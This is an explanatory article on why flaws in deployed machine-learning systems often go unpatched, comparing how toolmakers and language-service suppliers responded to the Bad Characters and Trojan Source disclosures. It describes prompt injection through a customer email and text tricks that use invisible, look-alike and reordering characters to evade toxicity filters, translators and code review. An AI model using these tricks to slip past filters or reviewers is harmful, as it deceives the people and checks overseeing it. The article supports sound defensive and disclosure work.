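# Why vulnerabilities in deployed machine-learning systems often stay unpatched

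## What it means to patch a machine-learning system

A patch is a change that a software maker sends out after release, usually to correct a fault. Many patches close security flaws. An outsider finds a way to make the program do something its owner never allowed and reports it, and the maker ships a corrected version weeks or months later. Machine-learning systems, such as spam filters, face recognition, translation services and chatbots, contain much of the same kind of code, but their abilities come from a large set of numbers that no programmer wrote. A training procedure adjusted those numbers until the system's outputs fitted example data. When a flaw lies in the numbers, makers often repair it late, repair only part of it, or leave it alone. The security researchers Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, who reported nearly the same flaw to makers of both kinds of software, proposed five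 explanations: the cost of retraining, professional culture, expectations of dependability, press attention, and the maturity of the technology and its market.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

Much of the vocabulary comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between the people who find flaws and the organisations that must deal with them. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) applies CERT/CC's definitions to machine learning. Under these definitions, a vulnerability is a condition or behaviour of a system that lets someone violate its security policy, written or unwritten. Programming mistakes, careless settings, design decisions and changes in the outside world can all cause vulnerabilities. As an example of an outside change, stickers on stop signs became a threat to machine-learning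 systems only when cars began using those systems to recognise the signs.

A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, while a mitigation leaves the code in place and makes it harder to exploit or less harmful, for instance by filtering its inputs. A company that says it has "addressed" a report may have done either, so the flaw may still be there.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a vulnerability tells the vendor (the organisation that makes and supplies the system) privately before publishing. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* traces the process from discovery through validation, prioritisation and remedy to public notice and deployment. Whoever runs the product deploys the remedy, and that may not be the vendor. In the meantime, the parties keep an embargo, an informal agreement to publish nothing until a set date. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability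 Disclosure Policy* sets a default of 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch exists, and allows more time for hard changes such as revising a technical standard. Waiting is also risky because attackers may find the flaw independently, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies note in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026).

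A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities within a stated scope. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry gives a vulnerability an identifier in a public catalogue, which held about 140,000 entries by August 2020. Commercial scanners match installed software against this catalogue. US government rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that "known" in practice means that the flaw has a CVE identifier. Security teams that work from the catalogue may never hear of a flaw outside it.

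### The parts of a deployed system

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the model, which is only the set of numbers that training produced, from the system, which also includes the software, sensors, rules and hardware around it. People often say "the model" when they mean the whole product. If a company connects a chatbot to its customer-service inbox, for example, the software that passes each email to the model is part of the system but not part of the model.

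The first part of the system, input handling, is ordinary code that receives the email, unpacks the attachments and decodes the text. A malformed attachment might crash the unpacking code, or the decoder might let through invisible characters, so that the machine processes a different text from the one an employee sees. Programmers can fix either flaw by editing the code they wrote.

The text then goes to the tokenizer, which splits it into words and fragments of words and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The tokenizer is also code, and some of its flaws can be fixed in code. If a customer can type a string that the tokenizer converts into a unit reserved for the system's own use, an engineer can make the tokenizer treat that string as plain text. Changing the list itself is harder, because the model learned during training what each number stands for. If the vendor renumbers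 the units or splits words differently, the model receives gibberish until it is at least partly retrained.

A vulnerability can also lie in the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does with its input. For example, the customer's email might contain a sentence telling the chatbot to forward other customers' correspondence, and the model might treat that sentence as an instruction from its operator. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The model's tendency to follow such instructions comes from its weights, and to change them the vendor has to train the model further or retrain it from scratch.

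An output filter may then check the reply before anyone sees it. Some filters are lists of forbidden strings, which an engineer can edit in minutes. Others are trained models, usually smaller than the one they check, and fixing a flaw in one of these requires retraining it.

The last part is the surrounding application, the code that sends the reply, looks up orders and stores the passwords. If it lets the chatbot forward any message to any address, an engineer can remove that permission without changing the model.

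Fixing the weights, the tokenizer's list, or any filter that is itself a trained model can involve retraining. Other repairs are ordinary software engineering, including repairs to the underlying libraries. TensorFlow, a widely used toolkit for building and running models, has had familiar kinds of memory errors, and Spring and colleagues see no difficulty in handling those under existing procedures.

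A single reported flaw can also be addressed in more than one part of a system. The forwarding trick works because the model obeys the email and because the application lets it forward things. Withdrawing that permission stops the theft, but the model still obeys such instructions, so the next application built on it could be vulnerable too. The change may be enough for this product, but it only mitigates the flaw in the model.

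### Two repairs compared

A missing bounds check is one of the simplest security flaws. A program with this flaw might reserve memory for 64 characters and copy in its input without checking the length. If the input is 100 characters long, the last 36 overwrite whatever is stored next to that memory, and an attacker who chooses those 36 carefully may be able to take over the program.

The person who found the bug sends the vendor an input that triggers the crash. An engineer runs it, sees which function failed, and traces the failure to a line that copies the input without checking its length. She adds a check that rejects any input longer than 64 characters. She runs the original input again and gets an error message instead of a crash, then runs the product's existing tests to see whether anything else broke. The vendor ships the new version with a notice that all earlier ones are vulnerable,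 so users can tell from their version number whether they are safe. The added check also blocks every overlong input that could reach that line, including those nobody tried.

Conventional repairs do not always go smoothly. Lohn and Hoffman (2022) point out in *Securing AI* that the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, were slow to arrive and slowed the machines down. Still, security staff have learned to expect a localised change to the code.

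Spring and colleagues work through an example of the other kind of repair. Researchers designed a T-shirt pattern that prevents two popular person-detection models from detecting its wearer. The vendor of a security camera built on such a model receives the report, and an engineer confirms that the camera fails to detect a person wearing the shirt. She then looks for the cause, but, as Spring and colleagues put it, "we do not know what lines of code to change". The model consists of millions of weights, a great many of which contribute to every detection, and none of them is a mistake in the way that a missing comparison is.

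She can collect pictures of people in such shirts, label them as people, add them to the training data and retrain the model. Retraining produces a new set of weights, but nobody can tell how the model's behavior has changed by reading them. To learn whether the repair worked, she has to run the new model on many test pictures of people in patterned shirts and measure how often it misses them. She also has to measure its error rate on ordinary pictures, because retraining may have made it worse at those.

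Lohn and Hoffman give an example of such rates. Image classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, make errors when someone adds a faint pattern of noise to the picture. The winning entry in a competition to fix this needed additional training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. The underlying work dates from 2019 and concerns one kind of model and one kind of attack, so the numbers are a poor guide to what a vendor could achieve today. But anyone who retrains a model to remove a misbehaviour still has to measure how often it comes back.

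Error rates are an awkward basis for security. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 shirts and the new model catches every one. At 95 percent confidence, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts of the same kind has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses might serve as a model's security policy, but they note that an attacker can deliberately feed the system inputs that would otherwise be rare.

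Outsiders also have little to check. Apple's face-unlocking software had a vulnerability catalogued as CVE-2019-8760, and according to the entry, Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Spring and colleagues could find no further details from Apple. The entry identifies the vulnerability but doesn't include how often the improved models still fail.

### Machine-learning flaws in the CVE catalogue

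Those observations come from a thought experiment in which Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers like any other flaws, and traced the consequences from discovery to response.

The paper first considered gradient descent, the way most neural networks are trained, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. CERT/CC had warned in a 2020 note that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attackers' choosing. Under a literal reading of the CVE rules, the paper concluded, the problem deserved an identifier. But nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no vendor to notify. The problem scored 10.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which assumes a reasonable worst case, because somebody might use the method in a car. Many of CERT/CC's own analysts preferred to file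 it as a general category of weakness, partly because many organisations require their staff to fix anything with a CVE identifier promptly, and the only known remedy was layers of defence around the model.

Identifiers for individual trained models fit the catalogue better, since a model has a version and often a maker, and they allow more specific advice. The paper suggests countering the T-shirt with infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one, or with a dress code. But according to the paper, every trained model in 2020 was vulnerable to an attacker who knew how its makers had defended it, so every released system would have an open entry for an unknown length of time. The paper also predicts a clash over disclosure practices, because researchers who attack models tend to publish without warning anyone first.

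The paper makes no strong recommendation either way, which seems fair given how evenly its authors' colleagues split. Practice has since moved towards using the catalogue. FLARE-AI, an open-source platform for reporting AI flaws, now passes reports to CERT/CC among others, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* quotes one of the project's advisers as saying that CERT/CC can issue CVE identifiers for them. An identifier would help news of a flaw reach everyone who builds on the same model, but it would not supply a fix.

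### Four differences, as CSET saw them in 2022

Lohn and Hoffman's report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, is an early attempt to identify which disclosure rules would have to change. It lists four ways in which machine-learning vulnerabilities tend to differ from conventional ones, and it allows exceptions to all four.

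Patching may be harder because repairs often fix only part of a vulnerability, and they cost money or reduce performance. For example, OpenAI left a known bug in its language model GPT-3 because it judged that the bug wasn't critical enough to justify retraining, at an estimated $4.6 million.

**Many systems will be inherently vulnerable**, with flaws that the vendor knows about but cannot or will not remove. Lohn and Hoffman attribute this to cost, lost performance and the lack of any complete fix. They also mention early evidence that defences can work against each other. Training a model to resist attempts to hide a tank may make it easier to trick into detecting tanks that are not there. They compare inherently vulnerable systems to old software that its maker no longer supports, like the Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack of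 2017.

**A vulnerability can be specific to one user.** A phone that adapts to its owner's face has a slightly different model from every other phone. A deceptive picture that unlocks one phone may fail on the next, so a security team can no longer tell from the version number who is at risk. This applies to models that adapt on the device or that customers fine-tune (train further on a little of their own data). It applies much less when thousands of customers share a single model on the vendor's servers.

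Demonstration attacks are less useful in practice. A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool the camera from every angle and in every frame, because one correct detection reveals the launcher. Lohn and Hoffman concluded that people who find vulnerabilities could publish working attacks on machine learning with less risk than attacks on ordinary software.

The last of these now looks the weakest. It relies on cameras, lighting and physical objects, whereas an instruction hidden in an email is plain text that anyone can copy and resend. A year later, Musser and colleagues, including Lohn, drew up a list that left this point out but kept the difficulty of patching. They also questioned what counts as a vulnerability, because a person wearing sunglasses may be attacking a face-recognition system or may just be out in the sun.

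## One text flaw reported to two industries

The five explanations grew out of two rounds of reports in 2021. Boucher, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and Anderson, his supervisor, had found ways to write text that looks ordinary on a screen while a computer processes something different. They reported the problem to companies that supply translation and other language systems, and a closely related problem to the makers of programming languages, code editors and code-hosting sites. Most of the toolmakers did something about it, but as far as the two researchers could tell, most of the language companies did not.

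### How text can change without looking different

Computers store text as a sequence of numbers, and nearly all websites use the numbering of a standard called Unicode. It covers more than 140,000 characters from 154 scripts, along with control characters that have no visible shape. Some of these set the direction of the text, which an Arabic newspaper needs when it quotes a phrase in English. Display software applies these control characters when it draws the text, but a tokenizer usually works from the stored characters, so a model can receive different units for two sentences that look identical on a screen.

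*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) exploits this gap in four ways. The simplest uses invisible characters. Suppose someone inserts a zero-width space, which takes up no room, after the "te" of "technology" in the sentence "The technology is there to do it". A reader sees no change, but instead of a common word, the tokenizer now finds "te", a character that may not be in its vocabulary, and "chnology". One English-to-French model translated the plain sentence correctly. After the researchers inserted a few invisible characters, it produced a sentence about the "chnologie" of the environment.

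Homoglyphs are different characters that look the same, such as the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic look-alike. At the time of the research, Google Translate translated "paypal" into Russian as "PayPal", but when the researchers swapped in the Cyrillic letter, it gave the Russian word for "father".

Reorderings use the direction controls. For example, an attacker can store the digits 4321 behind a control character that makes the screen show 1234. When a model translated a sentence displayed as "Send money to account 1234" into French, the account number in the translation was 4321, because the model had translated the stored digits.

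Deletions rely on characters left over from the teletype. If an attacker inserts an extra letter followed by a backspace character, the model receives both even though neither appears on the screen. This is harder to use in practice because most programs drop the deleted letter when someone copies the text, so the attacker has to send the raw text to the system directly.

### What the tests found

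The attack needed no access to a model's weights. The researchers' program started with 32 random ways of editing a sentence and ran each edited version through the model. It then combined and altered the edits over at most ten rounds, keeping whichever did more damage. For translation, damage meant how far the output moved from the original translation. The program took about seven minutes per sentence, but an attacker could often do without it. In his doctoral thesis, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, Boucher (2024) recalls that when the researchers edited sentences by hand, the first or second random attempt tended to work.

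Boucher and colleagues tested eight models, five open-source and three commercial services. They reported that a single edit could significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and that three edits left most models functionally broken.

The translation test used 500 sentences and a model published by Facebook. The edits spoiled the translations, and the researchers could also choose edits that at least doubled the model's running time, which might let someone overload a translation service. For toxicity detection, they edited 250 abusive comments and gave them to a classifier published by IBM. Look-alike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75 percent. In one example, editing an insult lowered its toxicity score from 96.8 percent to 8.2 percent.

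Attackers could also choose which answer they wanted a model to give. After five edits, a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another gave the chosen answer up to 80 percent of the time. Without edits, the figure would have been about 33 percent, because the chosen answer was sometimes the right one. A model that labels the names of people and places gave the chosen label up to 90.2 percent of the time.

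Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's classifier, the name-labelling model or a model that detects emotions. Boucher suspects that the models' training data included such characters or, more likely in IBM's case, that the tokenizer discarded them. If the tokenizer did discard them, it blocked one form of the attack, possibly by accident.

The commercial tests were much smaller because the researchers had to pay for each query. The researchers used 20 sentences each for Google Translate and Microsoft's Azure translation service, and 50 abusive comments for Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. All three services were vulnerable, and edits found by attacking one translation service also worked against the other. Twenty sentences are enough to show that a service has the flaw, but too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed.

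This should not have been a complete surprise to the vendors, because engineers who worked on spam had known for years that attackers used zero-width characters. Boucher points to a 2018 discussion of these characters in blackmail emails among developers of SpamAssassin, a spam filter. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which appeared two months before *Bad Characters*, identified 24 zero-width characters that could mislead language systems. It also describes a phishing campaign from late 2018 in which attackers got malicious links past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by putting such characters inside them.

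### From translations to source code

On 26 June 2021, eight days after *Bad Characters* first appeared online, the researchers thought of using reorderings in source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns source code into instructions for the machine, while some languages instead use an interpreter, which runs the code directly. Both process the characters in their stored order, as a tokenizer does. Most languages reject stray control characters among the commands but allow nearly anything inside quoted text and comments, the notes programmers leave for one another.

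Boucher gives an example in Python. Alice has 100 in her bank account, and a short function is supposed to subtract 50. On the screen, the function opens with a comment that ends in the word "return", followed by the subtraction. In the stored text, the comment ends before "return", which is a command, so the function stops before it subtracts anything and Alice keeps her 100. A direction control makes the command look like part of the comment on the screen, so a colleague who reviews the code sees nothing wrong with it.

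Boucher and Anderson called this attack Trojan Source and eventually demonstrated it in 12 programming languages. It matters most for open-source software, where a stranger can submit a change to a library that thousands of programs use. The attack gets around human review, which is the main safeguard against malicious changes.

There was little sign that anyone was exploiting the flaw in source code. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, searched over a billion code submissions from January to mid-October 2021 for the telltale pattern and found 7,444 matches. The researchers judged 98.8 percent of them false alarms. Among the rest they found similar tricks, including some that merely made JavaScript code hard to read. On this evidence, real abuse of hidden characters was better documented in email than in source code.

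### How the two disclosures went

The table compares how the researchers handled the two flaws and what came of it.

| | Toolmakers (Trojan Source) | Language suppliers (Bad Characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 13 at first, later 19 | 4 |
| How they heard | Bounty platforms, web forms and email, then CERT/CC | Personal contacts |
| CVE identifiers | 2 | None mentioned |
| Shared forum | Yes, from September 2021 | None mentioned |
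| Agreed publication date | 1 November 2021, after a 99-day embargo | None mentioned |
| Bounties paid | $11,232 | None mentioned |
| Known response | Most took some action | Google acted, partially |

Between 25 July and 4 August 2021, the researchers sent the first 13 toolmakers a two-page summary of Trojan Source with suggested defences. Five used HackerOne or Bugcrowd, companies that sort incoming reports for clients. Replies often came within hours, but the platforms' staff closed many reports as harmless. Boucher thinks these services handle well-known kinds of flaw competently but tend to dismiss anything new, because they work within a scope the client sets. The researchers usually got further once they asked for a full-time employee of the client to look at the report. Some companies that handled their own reports also stalled, and in those cases the researchers turned to people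 they already knew.

Nine of the 13 had bug bounty programmes, and five paid. The payments were $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000. Two of the five had at first declined to pay.

CERT/CC took on the case on 9 September. It gave the vendors a shared message board for coordinating repairs and brought the number of recipients to 19. Several recipients had the authority to issue CVE identifiers, but none had done so by 18 October, when the researchers requested two from MITRE, which sponsors the CVE catalogue, and received them the same day. The researchers also wrote to a closed mailing list for maintainers of Linux systems, which accepts embargoes of up to 14 days. The embargo ended 14 days later. The whole embargo had lasted more than twice CERT/CC's default period.

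The three big code-hosting sites, GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, changed how they display code. GitHub, for example, now puts a warning above any file that contains direction controls. Among editors, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code and Emacs began highlighting suspicious characters, while Visual Studio and Sublime Text ignored the direction controls and showed the code in its stored order. The Rust team released a compiler warning on the day of publication, and GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, added one later. The maintainers of LLVM, which underlies a rival C compiler, put their check in a separate tool, so it protects only programmers who run that tool.

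Others declined. Oracle, which maintains Java, closed the report as "Not a Bug". Its staff argued that the deception lay in the submitted code rather than in Java, and that the Java team doesn't make tools for reviewing code. The Node.js team also said it was not a bug. Node.js runs JavaScript through an interpreter, so a false alarm could disrupt a program already in use. The team recommended code scanners instead. Python's developers said they might deal with the problem in a future version. The teams behind Google's Go and Microsoft's C# made no commitment.

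Boucher's list of patches probably describes the situation in 2022 rather than 2024. The thesis chapter draws on Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022), a paper about the disclosure, and one passage reports website traffic up to "just under four months" after publication. Toolmakers that had declined to patch may have changed their minds since.

Much less is on record about the language suppliers. Boucher and Anderson wrote in 2022 on Light Blue Touchpaper, their research group's blog, that they had told four suppliers before publication, but they don't name them. They tested models from five organisations: Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. The Hugging Face experiments seem to have been added only in the paper's December 2021 revision, which may explain the difference.

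When the two researchers gave a keynote talk earlier in 2022, only Google had acted. By the time of the blog post, they had heard that Microsoft was working on a fix. In his thesis, submitted in December 2023 and published in May 2024, Boucher writes that virtually nothing had changed more than two years after the first contact. Google was again the exception, as its translation service now appeared to withstand look-alikes and invisible characters, though reorderings still fooled it. He doesn't mention what became of Microsoft's fix.

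The phrase "more than two years" can't have been written before the second half of 2023, so somebody updated that passage after the 2022 paper. It is less clear how much they retested. An earlier chapter of the same thesis still presents the PayPal mistranslation as Google Translate's current behaviour, although a service that withstood look-alikes would no longer make that mistake.

Google may have repaired part of its search engine as well as its translator. Early in the research, a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. In later tests, which the researchers published in 2023, the same invisible character made almost no difference to Google's results. Look-alike characters and reorderings still affected them, and Microsoft's Bing showed little sign of any defence.

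### The five explanations as first stated

Boucher offers five possible reasons why machine-learning systems might get patches late or never. Retraining a large model takes time and costs money. Programmers who write operating systems expect to ship patches quickly, while data scientists come from a different culture. Expectations of dependability also differ between the two kinds of system, though he doesn't say whose. The press reflects these attitudes and gave Trojan Source far more coverage than *Bad Characters*. Machine-learning technology and its market are also less mature.

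He states all this in one paragraph and doesn't test any of it. The 2022 post on Light Blue Touchpaper gave a shorter list of reasons: culture, press interest, and the cost and delay of building, testing and releasing large models. The researchers also said only that the reasons "may include" these.

The explanations overlap a good deal. A team that regards occasional wrong answers as normal will see less reason to pay for retraining, and journalists who share that view will see less reason to cover the flaw. It is hard to say how much of the delay is due to cost, culture or the press.

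The cost of retraining doesn't seem to explain why this flaw stayed unpatched. One defence the researchers proposed to the language suppliers was to clean up the text before it reaches the model, which requires no retraining. A supplier would still have to check that the change didn't damage legitimate text in, say, Hebrew. That might take a while, but it hardly accounts for two years.

Boucher also points out that the flaw falls between security specialists and language-processing specialists, so each group can expect the other to deal with it. But responsibility was split among the toolmakers too, because either the compiler or the editor could block Trojan Source. Each team could say the fix was the other's job, and Oracle more or less did. Split responsibility may well slow repairs, but by itself it can't explain why one industry responded so much better than the other.

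### How much the comparison can bear

Boucher and Anderson described Trojan Source as a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed. In *Talking Trojan* (2022), the Light Blue Touchpaper post announcing their paper, they stress that one flaw affected many products at the same time and in similar ways. That makes it useful for comparing toolmakers with one another, for instance companies against non-profit projects. It is less useful for comparing toolmakers with language suppliers, because the researchers treated the two groups so differently.

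The language suppliers heard about the flaw through personal contacts. The researchers didn't use bounty programmes because they assumed at the time that these would not cover flaws in machine learning. Neither the thesis nor the blog mentions a CVE identifier, a shared forum or an agreed release date for the language suppliers. The toolmakers had all three. Boucher noticed a clear rise in attention once he added the CVE identifiers to existing conversations, and he credits the countdown to publication with pushing companies to repair their software. So the toolmakers may have responded better partly because they were under more pressure.

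A study of a different industry suggests that a private message alone may achieve little. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined the public-facing systems of 129 organisations and found 475 security problems, such as missing protection against forged email. In March 2026 the researchers sent reports covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the more serious problems were gone, at the same rate whether or not the organisation had received a report. These were ordinary faults that administrators know how to repair. If a single private email makes as little difference to language suppliers, their silence may have little to do with machine learning.

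Two facts suggest that the channel doesn't explain everything. First, personal contacts revived stalled reports to the toolmakers, although those reports also had a deadline. Second, the developers of Julia, a programming language for scientific work, weren't among the 19 recipients and had no bounty, forum or advance notice. They learned of Trojan Source when everybody else did, and still changed the language to reject unclosed direction controls in comments and quoted text, as the researchers had recommended. The language suppliers could read *Bad Characters* from June 2021, but most apparently did nothing with it.

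The groups are also very small. Boucher and Anderson say only that most of the affected toolmakers took action. Suppose that 15 of the 19 did, along with one of the four language suppliers. If those 16 responders had been a random selection from the 23 organisations, the chance of including at most one language supplier would have been about 7 percent. If Microsoft's reported work on a fix also counts as action, there are 17 responders, and the chance of including at most two language suppliers is 27 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, since nobody picked the organisations at random and one company can own several of the products, but reclassifying one supplier shouldn't change the result that much.

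Most of the toolmakers' patches were mitigations. They warn the programmer, who decides what to do, and leave the language itself unchanged. GitHub's warning doesn't cover look-alikes or invisible characters. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) still lists Trojan Source among the threats to coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. The worry is that a person may approve a command that differs from the one on the screen. The paper relies on Boucher and Anderson's own account of what compilers accept, so it isn't new evidence that the patches failed.

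Although the two flaws were nearly the same, a warning was also an easier response for toolmakers than for suppliers of language systems. A compiler can print a message and leave the decision to the programmer. When a toxicity filter checks comments automatically, there is often no one to make that decision, so its makers have to choose whether to clean the text, reject it or let it through. Each choice will be wrong for some users, since direction controls and invisible characters have legitimate uses.

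Outsiders could also see the toolmakers' patches much more easily, because Rust and GitHub published security notices. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it without telling anyone, which is presumably why Boucher says only that Google "appears to have" updated its translator. He may have missed an unannounced fix at another supplier. But the language suppliers had far longer to act. The toolmakers had 99 days before publication, and the researchers were still finding vulnerable language systems two years on.

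Even if the gap is real, comparing only two industries can't show which of the five explanations is right, because the industries differ in retraining cost, culture, expectations, press coverage and maturity, and also in how they received the report.

Google and Microsoft received reports about both machine-learning products and other software, which allows a rough comparison within each company. Microsoft's response fits the authors' account fairly well. Its code editor and GitHub had defences soon after publication, while its translation service had at most a fix in progress in 2022. However, the C# team made no commitment. Google's response fits the account badly, because the Go team promised nothing while Google Translate, a machine-learning product, was repaired.

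## How often reported flaws are fixed, and cases left open for years

The 2021 disclosures covered one kind of flaw and about two dozen organisations. Larger samples come from penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. Cobalt, a company that sells these tests, records which findings its customers later fix.

According to the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), customers resolved 69 percent of all findings rated serious, but only 21 percent of those in applications built on language models. In the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), the figure for language-model applications was 38 percent, still the lowest for any type of test. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 77.3 percent for APIs, the interfaces programs use to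 exchange data.

These percentages describe Cobalt's customers, not the companies that make the models. A bank can change its chatbot's code, for example, but it can't retrain a model it rents. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* quotes the company's technology chief, who blames the low rate of fixes largely on flaws in the models and advises customers to test continuously instead of waiting for vendors. He may be right about the cause, but Cobalt sells the testing he recommends.

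### How solid the Cobalt figures are

The 2025 analysis drew on more than 16,000 tests at over 2,700 organisations over ten years, and the 2026 analysis drew on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. An unknown share of these tests covered language-model applications, which Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) describes only as "a specific subset".

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the sample size. The report lists the seven most common types of language-model finding in 2024, which range from 19.4 percent of the total down to 2.4 percent. The smallest total that yields all seven percentages is 165 findings. If there were 165, about 53 were serious, and customers fixed about 11 of those at the 21 percent rate. A sample of about 53 is compatible with a true fix rate anywhere between 12 and 33 percent, which is still far below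 69 percent. The actual sample was probably larger, since the 21 percent rate covers tests from 2022 to early 2025. The same method gives at least 402 findings for the 2026 data.

The comparison with 69 percent is a little unfair because that figure includes findings that customers have had up to ten years to fix, while Cobalt began testing language-model applications in 2022. Cobalt's *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) also gives a single-calendar-year rate for serious findings, which has stayed at about 55 percent. Using that rate reduces the gap from 48 percentage points to 34.

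A bigger difficulty is that many "language-model findings" have nothing to do with a language model. The most common type in 2024 was SQL injection, in which a program runs part of a user's input as a database command. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, both old web flaws, made up 29 percent of the findings. Suppose they made up the same share of the serious findings, and customers fixed 69 percent of them, as they did elsewhere. Those repairs would account for 20 percentage points of the 21 percent fix rate, so customers would have fixed almost nothing else. Alternatively, customers may also have neglected ordinary flaws in language-model applications. Retraining costs couldn't explain that, but hurried development could. Cobalt reports that companies often bring in security staff late because they are rushing to release these products.

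Prompt injection rose from 11.5 percent of the findings in 2024 to 37.6 percent by 2026. The share of serious findings that customers fixed also rose over that period, which suggests that the model's maker is not the only one who can do anything about such flaws. However, a "resolved" finding may only have been mitigated. In one of Cobalt's examples, testers got an AI tutor for schoolchildren to discuss unsuitable subjects, and they recommended stricter checks on its input and output and better standing instructions. In another, a fraud-detection tool revealed personal data, and the repair limited which data the tool could reach. None of the four case studies mentions retraining.

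Cobalt also reports that customers who fixed serious language-model findings took 19 days in its 2025 data and 36 days in its 2026 data. It called the 19 days a mean in its 2025 report but called both figures medians in a 2026 article. Both are probably medians, since the Cyentia Institute uses medians for the other fix times, including 37 days for all serious findings in 2024.

The 19-day figure leaves out the four-fifths of findings that nobody had fixed. A customer who fixes one easy flaw in a week and ignores nine hard ones would count as fast. Joe Brinkley, who wrote the 2026 article, argues that times rose because customers had moved on to harder repairs, including some that need retraining or a vendor's help. That fits the higher fix rate, but he gives no breakdown by type of repair. For whole organisations, Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) uses a better measure, the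 half-life, which is the number of days an organisation takes to fix half its high-risk findings, counting those still open. It ranges from 10 days for the best tenth of organisations to 249 for the worst. A half-life for language-model findings would be more informative than either the 19-day or the 36-day figure.

### How ordinary software compares

Even in conventional software, reported flaws often take weeks or months to fix. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) measured repair times from public records in *SoK*, a review that has not yet been peer reviewed. Google's Chrome browser team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes vulnerabilities to many vendors, gives them 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median repair time was between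 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. These medians cover only the flaws that vendors fixed.

Repair times held steady even though the number of new CVE entries more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In the most recent quarter, the median repair time at the Zero Day Initiative was 148 days, which may be an early sign of strain, though the quarter includes only 28 fixed cases.

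The share of reported flaws that get fixed varies much more than the time taken to fix them. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes that report flaws to code owners, and the table lists some of them alongside Cobalt's figures.

| Reports | Who had to fix them | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's team of flaw-hunters, 2019 to 2021 | Outside vendors | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own workflow | Open-source projects | 71% within 90 days |
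| Serious findings in all Cobalt tests, 2025 report | Cobalt's customers | 69% |
| Serious findings in language-model applications, 2026 report | Cobalt's customers | 38% |
| syzbot, an automated bug-finder, 2019 to 2023 | Outside maintainers | 26% within 90 days |
| Anthropic's bulk reports, checked first by a security firm | Outside maintainers | 25% |
| Serious findings in language-model applications, 2025 report | Cobalt's customers | 21% |
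| XBOW, an AI system, reporting through HackerOne | Outside organisations | 12% |
| Anthropic's bulk reports, sent directly | Outside maintainers | 5% |

In the programmes where outsiders sent reports in bulk, maintainers of ordinary software fixed between 5 and 26 percent of the reported problems. A fix rate of 21 percent therefore doesn't by itself suggest that machine learning is unusual. The programmes differ in the severity, age and validity of what they report, and Lbath and colleagues warn against attributing the differences in fix rates to the reporting route alone. Cobalt's customers also had a stronger reason to act than the maintainers did, because they had paid for the test.

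Conventional patches aren't always complete or promptly installed either. The review cites a study in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. It also cites Verizon's figure that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities known to be under attack in 2025.

### Flaws that pass through a language model

Cobalt's figures combine flaws that involve a model with flaws that are only in the software around one. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, using 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities from 230 open-source components used for AI. Five researchers read the descriptions, demonstration attacks and patches, and judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. An attacker could exploit 75 of the other 116 without the model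 doing anything. Only the remaining 41 required the model to take part, for example by writing a harmful command that the surrounding program then ran.

Those 41 flaws took more work to fix than the 75 others. Their patches changed a median of 43 lines of code, compared with 14 for the others, although the median patch in both groups touched a single file. All the patches changed ordinary code around the model. The vulnerable part was what the program did with the model's output, so developers could restrict that without making the model better at refusing.

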